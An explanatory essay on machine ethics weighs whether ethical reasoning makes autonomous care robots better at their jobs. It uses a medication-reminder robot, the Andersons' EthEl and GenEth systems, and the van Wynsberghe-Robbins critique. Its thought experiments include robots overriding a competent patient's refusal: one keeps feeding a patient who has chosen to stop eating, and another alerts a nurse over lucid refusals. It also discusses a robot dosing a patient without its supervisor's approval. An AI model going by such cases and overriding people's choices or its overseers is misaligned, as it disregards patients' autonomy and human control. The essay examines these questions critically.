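# Whether ethical reasoning adds operational value to autonomous robots

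## What would it mean for ethical reasoning to be useful to a robot?

Machine ethics is research on giving machines ethical reasoning, so that a robot can work out which action is acceptable without a person telling it. Most of AI ethics is instead about how people should design, sell and use machines. Researchers disagree about whether ethical reasoning makes a robot better at its job, and a robot that hands out medicine can illustrate the disagreement.

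Suppose the robot works in an elderly man's home. At ten in the morning it brings him a pill, and he refuses it. He is competent and has heard the reminder. What should the robot do at half past ten?

One way to build a robot that reminds a man to take his medication is with fixed rules. The designer might have it remind him every thirty minutes and email his nurse after three refusals, or immediately for a short list of drugs. These rules reflect quite a lot of ethical reasoning, but the designer did all of it months earlier, when choosing the number of refusals and drawing up the list. The other way is to write a program that represents what is at stake (the good the drug would do, the harm of missing it, and the man's right to refuse) and weighs these afresh each time. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built a robot along these lines and described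 it in "Robot Be Good", published in *Scientific American* in 2010. They used Nao, a small humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics, and as far as they knew, theirs was the first robot to rely on an ethical principle to determine its actions.

On most mornings the fixed-rule robot and the weighing robot might behave identically. The question is whether the weighing ever earns its keep.

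Machine ethicists call a machine that weighs ethical considerations an artificial moral agent, or AMA. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who oppose building such machines, define an AMA in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018) as a robot that can reason morally about a situation "without the direct real time input from a human user". They add that the reasoning has to aim at more than safety and security. The definition doesn't require the robot to be conscious or to be something people could sensibly blame.

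### Moor's four kinds of agent

Most writers classify machines using a scheme that the philosopher James Moor first proposed in 2006 and restated in his 2009 article *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*.

- An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is the robot camel jockey in Qatar, which reduced the need to exploit children as riders. Even a digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
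- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, typically to do with safety or security. A cash machine checks the balance and pays out the right sum. It behaves honestly, and nothing inside it represents honesty.
- An explicit ethical agent identifies ethical information about many kinds of situation, works out what to do, and finds a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor had to go to fiction for his example: Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act.
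- A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements too, and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. A normal adult human is the standard case.

A machine can rank high in this scheme and still behave badly. Moor points out that a virus can turn a home computer into an implicit *unethical* agent that sends spam, with bad behaviour built in just as good behaviour is built into the cash machine. An explicit agent can also be crude. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, imagine a driverless car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and, when a crash is inevitable, swerves towards the smaller number because that maximises happiness. The car would qualify as an explicit agent, and they think engineers could probably build a very simple version now.

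The dispute depends on the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford et al., 2019), a reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, the philosopher Alejandro Rosas describes an implicit agent as one whose program consists of rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x". Those rules follow from ethical principles, but only the programmers use the principles. The fixed-rule medicine robot is an implicit agent in this sense. Formosa and Ryan explain explicit agents with Moor's comparison to a chess program, which represents the board and the legal moves and calculates a good one. An explicit ethical agent would likewise represent an ethically significant situation and a set of rules, norms or virtues, and use them to calculate a good action.

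The line between implicit and explicit agents is sometimes blurry. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, an earlier version of his article, Moor (2007) allowed that the difference may sometimes be "only a matter of degree", and that an explicit agent might merely act as if it had general principles. Taken literally, the "as if" would let a designer turn the fixed-rule robot into an explicit agent by adding rules until its choices matched those of the weighing robot. Formosa and Ryan require the program to represent moral considerations and compute with them, not just produce matching behaviour. By that standard, a robot that follows a list of rules remains an implicit agent however long the list gets. But they also count a neural network trained on ethical data as a potential explicit agent, and it can be hard to tell what the parts of a neural network represent.

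Writers differ on whether the label AMA covers implicit agents or only explicit ones. Tolmeijer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, report its use for any machine with ethics as part of its programming. Poulsen and colleagues include implicit agents in their joint summary, while Rosas, later in the same paper, reserves the label for explicit ones. Aijaz (2026), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, also ties it to Moor's explicit agents. The narrow use is more helpful because the broad one includes machines that nobody opposes, such as cash machines. Formosa and Ryan observe that no one objects to safe and reliable machines, and they read the critics as wanting designers to stop at implicit agents. The disagreement is therefore about explicit agents, and "AMA" means an explicit agent from here on.

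The disagreement over whether ethical reasoning is useful to a robot does not depend on whether the robot is conscious, though terms like "moral agent" can suggest that it does. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates a demanding sense of "artificial moral agent", in which the machine would have rights and responsibilities, from a modest sense borrowed from software engineering, which involves neither. Moor again uses chess to argue for the modest sense. A chess computer plays well without any awareness because it receives adequate information about the game and processes it well, and he sees no reason why ethical decisions must be different. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), the roboticist Alan Winfield counts a machine of his own as an explicit ethical agent, since it models the consequences of its possible next actions and chooses among them by rules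 for minimising harm. He also calls it an "ethical zombie" because it does this without awareness.

Someone could reject all of this and believe that real ethics needs a mind, but still want to know whether the robot that weighs considerations looks after the old man better than the other robot does.

### Two robots with the same body

The useful comparison is between two robots with the same body, sensors, and skill at moving about and understanding speech. One has ethical reasoning. The other has restraint by design, which means guards, fixed prohibitions, limits on place, time and task, and points at which a human must decide. Ethical reasoning has operational value if the first robot does the job better than the second, counting harm avoided as part of the job. A comparison with a robot that has no restraints at all would prove very little, because the robot with ethical reasoning will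 do better.

Comparing robots with equal bodies keeps us from crediting ethical reasoning with benefits that come from better engineering. If the weighing robot also has a better camera, and so notices that the man is too drowsy to understand the reminder, the benefit comes from the camera. Formosa and Ryan cite a similar objection from Keith Miller and colleagues about an experiment in which a guard robot could not save everyone from falling into a hole. Miller's group wrote that a more capable robot would have solved that problem, but more ethics would not have.

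Real machines will often mix the two approaches. Adam Poulsen, the lead author of the 2019 replies, describes a self-driving wheelchair that must stop when its proximity sensors detect something close. It could also let an impatient user take over the steering, out of regard for the user's independence, and take the controls back when a collision threatens. Such a machine should be compared with a twin that keeps the proximity stop and lacks only the part that responds to the user's values.

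The comparison also depends on how the robot's job is described, and that description can decide the result. If the job is to make sure the man takes his pills, the best robot is one that nags him until he gives in. If the job is to care for a competent adult, then overriding his refusal for no good reason counts against the robot. Erica Neely, a philosopher who contributed to the Poulsen and colleagues reply, points out that nobody can call a knife good without knowing whether it is for buttering bread or butchering a deer. She thinks a care robot "could well be improved" by being an AMA. A robot whose function is only to extend what its owner can do may not need to be one.

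As for what the restrained twin would rely on, van Wynsberghe and Robbins propose three substitutes for ethical reasoning:

- Safety features. A lift door has a sensor so that it does not close on people, and a lawn mower has a guard over its blades. On the medicine robot this might be a lock that makes a double dose impossible.
- Limits on use. People do not take chainsaws into daycare centres. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google, can surprise its own designers without alarming anyone, because all it can do is play Go. A care home could likewise let the robot handle only drugs that are safe to miss for a day.
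- A human who decides. Corti is an AI system that listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk that the caller is having a heart attack. It passes the estimate to the operator, who chooses what to do. The medicine robot could ring the nurse at the first refusal and do nothing else until she answers.

Each of these still relies on moral judgement, but it comes from the engineer who designs the lock, the manager who draws up the list of drugs, or the nurse who picks up the phone. The robot doesn't need to make any moral judgements itself.

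### Critical, unique or valuable

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that "no critical or unique operational function appears to be gained" by giving robots ethical reasoning. "Critical" and "unique" are different claims, and a function could be valuable without being either.

Ethical reasoning is critical to a job if a robot cannot do the job without it. It is unique if nothing else makes the same contribution. It is valuable if adding it makes the robot better at the job, even after accounting for the new errors and risks it introduces.

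The critics' strong words reflect claims that some defenders have made. They quote Wendell Wallach, who wrote that robots able to make moral decisions will become a technological necessity, which amounts to calling the ability critical. They also quote the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz, who claims the ability is unique when he calls building morally competent robots "the only way to minimize human harm". Other defenders claim much less. Poulsen grants that a care robot without ethical reasoning is functional, but he objects that it takes no account of what the individual user values and argues that users would have a better experience if it did. His claim could hold even if evidence refuted Wallach's or Scheutz's.

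If ethical reasoning is critical to a job, it is also unique for that job, because a substitute that did the same work would show that the job could be done without it. But it can be unique without being critical. Perhaps only a robot that actually used a principle can truthfully cite it when the man asks why it called his nurse, but he gets his pills either way. Ethical reasoning could even be critical without being valuable, since a robot might need it to do some job at all and still do the job so badly that everyone would be better off if no robot did it.

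The most important case here is ethical reasoning that is valuable to a robot but neither critical nor unique. Anti-lock brakes are a fair parallel. Cars stopped for decades without them, and a skilled driver can get much of the same effect by pumping the pedal. Most drivers are still better off with them on a wet road, but they can lengthen the stop on loose gravel. "Valuable" therefore has to mean a net improvement, and whether there is one may depend on the surface.

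So someone can accept that ethical reasoning is neither critical nor unique and still consistently think that robots should have it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins advise against building it in, but that advice needs a further premise. The premise could be that ethical reasoning brings no net improvement, or that moral machines carry dangers which a modest improvement would not justify. Either might be true, but each needs its own support.

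Value in this sense doesn't settle who should decide, either. Moor notes that a robot might be perfectly competent to choose a person's next meal, but that she would probably still prefer, with good reason, to choose it herself. He wants people to judge a robot's ethical competence empirically, situation by situation, much as they judge a human decision-maker's. When van Wynsberghe and Robbins wrote, there were very few such robots to judge. As late as 2019, Winfield knew of no explicit ethical agents in real-world use, only a handful of laboratory prototypes built to test whether such machines were possible.

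## Why do critics say that ethical reasoning adds no critical function?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins were answering people who think that robots will have to reason ethically sooner or later. Besides Wallach's remark about technological necessity, they quote a chapter by Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen, who called artificial moral agents "necessary and, in a weak sense, inevitable". Something can be necessary without being inevitable, but writers on machine ethics tend to treat the two claims as one because both seem to follow from the same argument. Robots are moving into hospitals, homes and armies, the argument goes, and will face ethical choices there, so somebody will have to equip them to choose well.

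### Scheutz's case for necessity

Scheutz gives a detailed version of that idea in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*. He argues that designers cannot foresee everything a robot will meet, so precautions that work in the situations they considered may do nothing, or even cause harm, in others. In one of his imagined cases, a cat climbs onto a stationary robot vacuum cleaner, then leaps off in fright when it starts up and sprains a leg. In another, a warehouse robot stops abruptly as a worker dashes past, as its obstacle avoidance requires, and the worker runs into it.

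Scheutz considers whether the designers could add better rules. Suppose a robot has the rule "in situation S, do A", and A turns out to be wrong in S.

1. The designers write a list of forbidden actions and make the robot check it before acting. It no longer does A, but it may now do nothing at all.
2. Doing nothing may be wrong too, so they add inaction to the list. The robot now picks the permitted action with the highest utility, a number for how well an action serves its goals.
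3. In some situations every option is on the list, inaction included. The robot has nothing left to pick from, and the rule gives no answer.
4. They could let the robot fall back on whichever forbidden action has the highest utility. But the utility figures may not reflect how serious the different wrongs are.
5. So they write moral costs into the figures. Ordinary costs still count, however. The robot might carry a badly wounded person to hospital when energy is cheap and only call for help when energy is dear. The designers must decide how to combine the two kinds of cost, and the right combination may change from one situation to the next.

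Scheutz concludes that the robot has to represent obligations, norms and values and reason with them, roughly as people do, and that no series of small repairs will be enough.

The hardest example for the critics involves a care robot whose patient can barely move. She wakes in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot has orders to consult a remote supervisor before giving any drug, but the wireless connection is down. It has information that this drug would not harm her. If it obeys its orders, she suffers needlessly. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would like a human to make such decisions, but the robot cannot reach one.

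Still, a designer could address Scheutz's case by adding one more rule: if the supervisor has not answered for ten minutes, the drug is on an approved list and the patient has had none that night, the robot should give one dose and record it. Nurses already work under similar standing orders. Scheutz could reply that the new rule will fail to cover some other case, and he would surely be right. But he does not estimate how often such cases occur or how much better a reasoning robot would handle them. Without those estimates, he has shown that rules leave gaps, but not that only ethical reasoning can fill them.

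Scheutz's cat example also does little to support his case. A robot that cannot detect a cat cannot reason about harming it, and a pressure sensor in the lid would have spared the animal. Scheutz sets perception aside to concentrate on decisions, but much of the harm in his examples comes from what the robot fails to perceive. He also urges engineers to copy human moral competence while admitting that nobody yet knows what it consists of.

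The critics' quotation of Scheutz's remark about "the only way to minimize human harm" lacks a qualification that appears in the version of the chapter on his laboratory's website: "short of prohibiting the deployment of autonomous robots (which is not realistic)". He may be right that a ban on every autonomous robot is unrealistic. But van Wynsberghe and Robbins have narrower alternatives in mind, such as keeping robots out of particular jobs or keeping a person in charge of particular decisions, and it's much less obvious that these are unrealistic.

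### The argument against

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins go through their opponents' reasons one by one. The parts that bear on usefulness fit together like this:

1. A machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home needs training so that it is safe with the residents, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics.
2. Machines with no moral role can do valuable work in such situations. Corti is the critics' example, since the emergency operator still makes every decision.
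3. Where a machine could hurt people, engineers have always dealt with the danger through safety features or limits on its use.
4. If a "moral" machine is only one that does not hurt people, "safe" is the right word for it. If it is something more, machine ethicists have to explain what.
5. The other reasons for building moral machines, such as winning public trust and preventing misuse, fail as well.
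6. So ethical reasoning appears to give a robot no critical or unique function.

This is an argument by elimination, so even if every reason offered so far is bad, a good one could still turn up. The critics seem aware of this, since they write only that no such function "appears" to result and finish by asking machine ethicists for better reasons.

Critics use the distinction between situations and roles to challenge the claim that moral machines are inevitable. If the claim means that people will inevitably give robots a moral role, Corti shows that they can choose not to. If it means only that robots will inevitably appear in places such as hospitals, it is true but trivial, since hospitals already have microwaves and coffee machines.

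Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that Scheutz's reasoning would make even a kettle a moral agent. Scheutz writes that any ordinary situation can become one in which whatever the robot does may harm somebody. If harm includes leaking personal data, then every device with an internet connection can cause it, including televisions, fridges, alarm clocks and kettles. Each would need ethical reasoning, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins call "simply untenable".

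The charge is unfair as it stands, because Scheutz is writing about machines that select among actions, which a kettle doesn't do. The critics notice that he assumes autonomy but leave the assumption out when they discuss kitchen appliances. A milder version of the charge is fair, because the vacuum cleaner is Scheutz's own example and he wants moral competence in autonomous robots generally. Formosa and Ryan, who are on his side of the wider dispute, put robotic vacuum cleaners among the machines that need no advanced moral capacities. Ben Byford, who presents a podcast on machine ethics and contributed to the replies by Poulsen and colleagues, has a more practical answer for the connected home. The devices mostly report to a central hub, so one moral agent in the hub could serve them all, if the home needed one.

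### What Corti can and cannot show

The philosopher Fabio Fossa, another contributor to those replies, thinks Corti is the wrong example. Machine ethicists are interested in machines that carry out a whole task unsupervised, but Corti needs a human operator to send the ambulance. Fossa also argues that a moral role comes with the task, so designers can't choose whether to delegate it. If a job requires moral judgement when a person does it, anyone who automates the whole job delegates the moral role too, even if they never thought about it.

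Fossa thinks this leaves few options. Legislators can forbid the automation, though he thinks it naive to expect people to decide such things on purely moral grounds. Designers can make the machine freeze whenever a moral question comes up, but then it no longer works autonomously and loses its appeal. They can also ignore moral questions altogether, or build a machine that chooses between alternatives under moral constraints. Fossa prefers the last option but acknowledges that it may be impossible.

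Fossa is right that Corti proves little about machines that work alone. Corti is one useful system that leaves the moral decisions to a person, but the critics' argument holds only if this is possible in every case that matters.

A fully automated emergency line is a weaker case for ethical reasoning than its proposer supposes, and the best objection comes from his co-author Rosas. Rosas compares Corti, which detects probable heart attacks in emergency calls, with a cash machine. The cash machine can act on its own because its arithmetic is completely reliable, but Corti is not yet reliable enough at detecting heart attacks. If it became as good as a human at that, Rosas thinks, people could let it send the ambulance itself. It would still need no ethical reasoning, because a programmer can write "probable heart attack, send ambulance" in advance. Rosas thinks only machines that can learn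 facts of every kind and move freely among people would need ethical reasoning.

Who is right may depend on how broad the job is. A line that handles only suspected heart attacks, with ambulances to spare, fits Rosas's description. A line that takes every call and has three ambulances for five callers has to rank the callers, though it might do so using a priority list that doctors drew up beforehand. Fossa's argument leaves out this possibility. Automating a job can give the machine a moral role while all the ethical reasoning stays with the designers. The medicine robot with fixed rules is an example. It decides when to tell a man's nurse that he has refused his medicine, which is a moral matter, but it does so without weighing any considerations.

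This gap also weakens the critics' argument. Engineers often give machines moral roles with fixed rules, and the interesting question is how well those rules work. But the critics write as though any machine with a moral role must be an artificial moral agent, so keeping robots from becoming moral agents seems to mean keeping them out of moral roles. Some roboticists now describe the moral role as part of a robot's job. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Reiter, Norman and colleagues give examples that include assistive robots that uphold the autonomy and dignity of elderly and disabled people. Such a robot has a moral role from the start, but that doesn't settle what kind of program it should run.

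The Andersons reply that they never claimed moral machines were inevitable. They argue that the need for machine ethics is inevitable, because engineers are already developing autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically. Where people disagree about the ethics, they would keep a human in the loop. Poulsen also drops the claim of inevitability and appeals instead to a worldwide shortage of carers. That shortage is a good reason to want robots that can fetch, lift and remind, but it is a reason to want robots that reason about ethics only if such reasoning would make them better at those tasks.

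Poulsen tries to supply that further step by imagining a therapy dog turned into a "moral dog" that understood the residents' values and acted on them. The residents would probably be better off with such a dog. The example is outlandish, as he says himself, but it exposes a gap in the critics' argument. Their own example of a therapy dog shows that an animal can be useful in a care home without ethical reasoning, but not that the reasoning would add nothing.

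*A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* (Sison and Redín, 2021) denies even that such agents are needed. It calls the need a "false inevitability", because robots face moral choices only where people have decided to put them. Just as governments that own landmines have no duty to use them or to invent better ones, nobody is obliged to put a car on the road that must decide by itself whom to hit. This is a fair answer to anyone who says that there is no choice, but not to someone who accepts that there is a choice and thinks the robot would do more good than harm. A driverless car that saves lives overall might be worth having even if it sometimes has to decide alone.

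Formosa and Ryan agree with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that not every machine that could hurt someone should reason ethically, and they accept that a toaster only needs to be safe. They object that this doesn't imply that no machine should reason ethically. The therapy dog, the heart monitor and Corti support the claim that some machines do well without ethical reasoning, which only a few defenders, perhaps including Scheutz, need to deny. To extend that claim to all robots, the critics would have to rule out the remaining jobs one at a time or find a feature that all of them share, and they rely on safety as that feature.

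### Guards, drivers and the word "moral"

The safety of older machines has depended partly on human judgement, which complicates Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's remark that machine ethicists are the first people to propose moral reasoning as a solution to problems of safety. Cars have had brakes and bumpers for about a century, but drivers' judgement has also done much to keep pedestrians alive. Drug trolleys likewise rely on the judgement of nurses. When engineers remove the person, they remove part of what made the machine safe, so the record of guards on lawn mowers and lifts is a poor guide to whether guards alone will be enough.

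Ethical reasoning doesn't necessarily have to fill the gap, because a driver avoids killing people mostly by looking, anticipating and braking. Better sensors and quicker brakes can replace much of that. Formosa and Ryan accept this, but base their case for ethical reasoning on the choices that remain, such as between two people's safety or between safety and a patient's wishes.

Critics also object to the word "moral". They borrow a phrase from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who called it a linguistic "trojan horse" that brings in human concepts with no counterpart in how a computer works. They worry that the word encourages users to believe the robot cares about them, and that manufacturers could profit from the mistake. Fossa shares some of this worry and would avoid talk of "agents". Neely does not see the problem, because neither utilitarian nor Kantian ethics is about having feelings.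 Utilitarians seek the greatest total welfare, and Kantians ask people to act on principles that any rational being could adopt. She is right about the theories, but most customers don't know them, and it would take research on customers to learn what they understand by "moral robot".

Critics also ask what makes a machine moral "above and beyond" safe. Winfield answers that it is the intention behind an act. Someone who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole in the pavement keeps her safe, and also acts ethically, because the act expresses care for her. He grants that robots have no intentions, but argues that their designers do and that the robot embodies them. However, the guard on a lawn mower embodies its designer's good intentions just as well. The Andersons give a better answer, based on behaviour. They want a robot to take the best action in the situation, even if it causes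 some harm, as when a robot pushes a small child over to stop him running in front of a car. A merely harmless robot could fail to meet that standard.

Once defenders have given an answer like this, the argument over the word has little bearing on whether the robot is useful. The same robot would do just as much good in the house whether its manufacturer sold it as "safe", "moral" or "considerate".

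### The burden of proof and the moratorium

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want to shift the burden of proof to machine ethicists, which seems fair for the strongest claims. Anyone who calls a technology necessary should show that no alternative would work. Someone who claims only that ethical reasoning would improve some robots has less to prove, but still needs evidence beyond thought experiments.

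Wallach, Allen and others hope that trying to build moral machines will teach people about morality, a benefit that does not depend on how well the machines work. The critics reply that human morality depends on emotion, circumstance and evolution, so programming an ethical theory reveals little about it. Formosa and Ryan answer with MedEthEx, the Andersons' program for advising on medical dilemmas. It extracted a principle from experts' judgements about particular cases, and the Andersons say that nobody had stated this principle before. Sison and Redín suspect that people could learn such things in other ways. A prototype could teach philosophers a great deal without being useful in practice, for example as a nurse.

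The critics propose a moratorium on the sale of robots "claiming to have ethical reasoning skills", which would let academics continue studying the issues while protecting buyers, other users and society at large. Winfield agrees with much of their case. He does not think explicit ethical agents are inevitable, and he doubts the wisdom of using them in the real world. If they ever became practical, he would want a public consultation first and then tighter regulation than other robots get. But in 2019 he called the moratorium premature because commercial development had not begun.

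His point about timing is now dated. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar report that people increasingly deploy large language models, the AI systems behind modern chatbots, as moral advisers and as autonomous agents that make ethical decisions. They surveyed 69 papers, published between 2020 and 2025, that evaluate how well the models do this. The evaluations mainly test whether a model matches human judgements about carefully chosen scenarios, which may be a poor guide to how it would reason in use. A moratorium would therefore now affect systems already in use, and neither its supporters nor its opponents have good evidence of what would be lost.

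A more basic objection is that a government normally needs a better reason to ban a product than that nobody has made a good case for buying it. Many products on sale would fail that test. If the danger is that customers will think the robot loves them, a rule against misleading advertising addresses it more directly. Such a rule would also be harder to evade, since a manufacturer could escape a ban on robots that claim to reason ethically by dropping the claim and leaving the software unchanged. And where customers know what they are getting, a ban protects them from their own choices, which many people would call paternalism.

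That last complaint is weaker in a care home, where the manager buys the robot and the residents live with it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins mention such indirect users, and the case for restricting sales is probably strongest on their behalf. But that case depends on the robots being dangerous, or at least untested, and the failure of machine ethicists' arguments doesn't show that the robots are either.

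### Making and acting

Sison and Redín think the critics reached the right conclusion for shallow reasons. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins mostly weigh benefits against drawbacks, so their argument depends on the latest evidence. Sison and Redín turn to Aristotle for an argument that would hold however much the machines improved.

On this view, moral agents are beings that act voluntarily, which means that their actions originate in them and they know what they are doing and why. A machine meets neither condition, because people set its goals and it chooses only the means, without understanding either. Sison and Redín add that will and understanding are inseparable from the life of a human being, so more code would not give them to a machine.

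Aristotle distinguished making (*poiesis*) from acting (*praxis*). Making produces something separate from the maker, such as a chair, which people can judge without knowing how it was made. Acting is done for its own sake and shapes the character of the person who acts. If two politicians give the same sum to the poor, one from generosity and the other for publicity, only the first has acted generously. Critics argue that robots only make things, so they can have technical excellence but not the kind that ethics is about.

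Even if all of this is correct, it is only a reason not to call a robot a moral agent, and Aristotle's distinction itself suggests how to test whether ethical reasoning is useful to a robot. If robots only make things, then people should judge their software by what it produces. When the medicine robot works well, the old man gets the drugs he needs and nobody bullies him about the one he has refused. If a program that weighs his health against his wishes achieves this on more mornings than a fixed schedule does, then it is the better technique.

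One part of the argument concerns performance. Sison and Redín hold that acting well takes practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for, and that machines cannot have it because they cannot operate outside the rules they are given. If so, a reasoning robot should go wrong in exactly the unforeseen cases for which Scheutz wants it, which would be a serious defect. But that prediction doesn't follow from the premise about rules. AlphaGo cannot depart from its algorithm either, and it still surprises its designers. Sison and Redín would say that board games have a fixed, external standard of success and ethics does not. That difference is real and makes the robot's performance harder to judge, but it doesn't show that the robot will perform badly.

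Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, takes a narrower position, allowing for artificial moral agents but asking which decisions they should not make. Such agents would lack phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience, and would therefore have no felt emotions and no moral standing of their own. Semler argues that these differences matter where a relationship or someone's responsibility is at stake, and that humans should make some of these decisions. A dying man might reasonably want his doctor to decide with him when to stop treatment, even if a machine would reach the same answer, though he may not mind which of them decides whether to remind him about a pill.

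## When is a safe robot not enough?

The medicine robot can do little harm. It carries pills, talks and sends messages, and a lock on its tray can prevent a double dose. But once the old man has refused his pill, these safety features don't determine what the robot should do at half past ten. Formosa and Ryan think safe design may be insufficient in three kinds of case.

- A robot can allow harm by doing nothing. A safe robot won't knock anyone into a river, but it won't try to pull anyone out either.
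- One person's safety can conflict with another's. A robotic triage nurse with too little medicine to go round has to leave somebody short, however carefully its makers built it.
- Safety can conflict with something else that matters. A robot built only to keep a patient safe would try to make sure he always took his medicine, whatever he wanted.

They also require that passing the decision to a human would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient, or "for some other reason unnecessary or inappropriate". The word "unnecessary" makes this condition almost meaningless, since anyone who already trusts the robot will think the human unnecessary. A more useful test is whether a person could make the decision in time and at a reasonable cost, which would exclude many cases.

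### Rescue, rationing and refusal

Designers can make a machine help people without giving it any ethical reasoning. A pendant that detects a fall and calls for help is an implicit agent that prevents harm. Problems arise when helping competes with another job. Suppose a robot carrying insulin to one resident finds another on the floor. "Falls come first" is a good rule, but it is wrong when the insulin is urgent and two nurses are already helping the man who fell. The case for ethical reasoning depends on how common such situations are, which Formosa and Ryan don't estimate.

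Rationing is less of a problem than it seems, at least in a hospital. A robotic triage nurse could follow a priority list that doctors drew up in advance, as an automated ambulance line could. If two patients tie, staff can choose between them and usually have minutes to do so. A driverless car about to crash cannot refer the decision to a person, which is why Formosa and Ryan return to cars so often.

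Fossa's example of a conflict between safety and another value, in the replies by Poulsen and colleagues, is more disturbing than a missed pill. He imagines a patient, perhaps a hundred years from now, whose illness has left her very weak but has not affected her judgement. A robot gives her food and water safely, meaning it never physically hurts her. One day she decides to stop eating and let herself die, but the robot keeps feeding her. The robot has not malfunctioned, and by the usual standard it has done nothing unsafe, but most people would think something had gone badly wrong.

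The example shows that designers have to care about more than safety, but not that the robot itself needs to weigh ethical considerations. A fixed rule that the robot must not feed a patient who refuses, and must call her doctor, would prevent the outcome Fossa describes. Somebody would still have to find out whether she is depressed, is in pain that a drug could relieve, or has had enough. But that takes conversation over several days, so there is time to involve a human.

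The pill example is a better test because the robot faces the same decision every day. Nobody wants it to call the nurse about every refusal, but it can't ask her whether a refusal warrants a call without calling her. So either the robot works out when to call, or someone has worked it out beforehand.

### How EthEl decides

The Andersons wrote a program called EthEl, from "ethical elder care", to make this decision, and by 2010 they had put its principle into the Nao robot. EthEl uses three duties from medical ethics: to prevent harm to the patient, do him good, and respect his autonomy. Philosophers call these prima facie duties, meaning that each is binding unless a stronger duty overrides it in a given case. For example, the Andersons explained in Scientific American that people should generally keep their promises, but should break a trivial one if that would prevent much harm.

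The program works like this:

1. An overseer, usually a doctor, enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could do, and how many hours that harm would take to develop. The doctor also enters the most good the drug could do and how many hours it would take for that good to be lost.
2. The program gives each available action a number for each duty. A positive number means that the action satisfies the duty, and a negative number means that it violates it. The original scale ran from −2 to +2.
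3. While the pill remains untaken, the numbers for reminding the man go up and the numbers for keeping quiet go down. The doctor's figures determine how fast.
4. The program subtracts one action's numbers from the other's, duty by duty, and checks the differences against an ethical principle.
5. It reminds the man once the principle favours reminding him over silence. If he refuses, it leaves the matter there until the principle favours alerting the overseer, which happens when he could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. Then it sends an email.

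The Andersons used a learning program to derive the principle from examples. They began with a dilemma that health workers often face, in which a patient rejects a treatment and the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. On their scale, this dilemma had 18 versions. They gave the program four of them, along with the answers they believed ethicists agreed on. The program produced a rule that also gave the agreed answers in the other 14. By this rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would do any harm or would deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit.

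The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a slightly simpler version that Anderson and Anderson, in *GENETH*, worked through in 2013. The robot has reminded the man, he has refused, and it can alert the overseer or not. Suppose the pill would only make him a little more comfortable. Alerting scores +1 for doing good and −1 for autonomy. Not alerting scores −1 and +1. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives a difference of +2 for doing good and −2 for autonomy. The same subtraction for three kinds of medicine gives these results:

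| What the medicine would do | Difference on preventing harm | Difference on doing good | Difference on autonomy | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm | +2 | 0 | −2 | Alert |
| Make him slightly more comfortable | 0 | +2 | −2 | Leave him alone |
| Remove debilitating symptoms | 0 | +4 | −2 | Alert |

The principle favours alerting the overseer if the difference is at least 1 on preventing harm or at least 3 on doing good. The slight comfort scores 2 on doing good, so the man's refusal stands, but relief from debilitating symptoms scores 4, so the robot alerts the overseer. A further clause confirms that leaving him alone is better when no harm is at stake and the benefit is small.

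In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson imagine a day for a fuller version of the robot. It reminds a resident to take a drug that would make him more comfortable. He is talking with someone and says he'll take it later, and the robot accepts the delay. Later it reminds him again, because a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in much pain without the drug. He doesn't respond. The robot explains the problem, still gets no answer, and goes to find a nurse.

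This behaviour seems sensible, but the robot's rule omits a condition in the health workers' rule, which applied only to refusals that were not fully autonomous, such as one made in pain or out of an irrational fear. The robot alerts the overseer about any refusal that could lead to harm, including a lucid and well-informed one, and none of the doctor's entries concerns the man's state of mind. Autonomy counts for −2 in all three rows of the table, so a man's autonomy gets the same weight whether he has thought about his treatment for years or is sulking.

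The Andersons could reply that the stakes are low, because the robot doesn't force the pill on anyone and the nurse can ask the patient why he refused. That's fair, but it means the nurse makes the difficult judgement about his autonomy and the robot only decides when she should come.

### What GenEth added

To build EthEl, the Andersons had to assume which duties mattered and how fine the scale should be. Their later system, GenEth, works these out in a dialogue with an ethicist. It starts with no duties and a principle under which all actions are equally good. The ethicist enters cases, names the better action in each, and lists the features that make it better. GenEth then narrows the principle until it fits every case.

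GenEth's most useful ability is to spot contradictions. If two cases are described by identical numbers but the ethicist has given them opposite answers, either one answer is wrong or the description leaves something out. GenEth then prompts the ethicist to change an answer, add a feature or widen the scale.

The 2013 paper on GenEth shows how this worked for medicine reminders. After a first case about harm, the ethicist entered one in which the pill would give slight comfort and the right action was to leave the patient alone. GenEth inferred a duty to *minimise* benefit. The ethicist rejected this and, when GenEth prompted for another reason to leave the patient alone, gave respect for his autonomy. In the next case, the pill would remove debilitating symptoms. Its benefit and other duties had the same scores as in the slight-comfort case, but the opposite action was right, so the ethicist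 widened the scale for benefit from one point in either direction to two.

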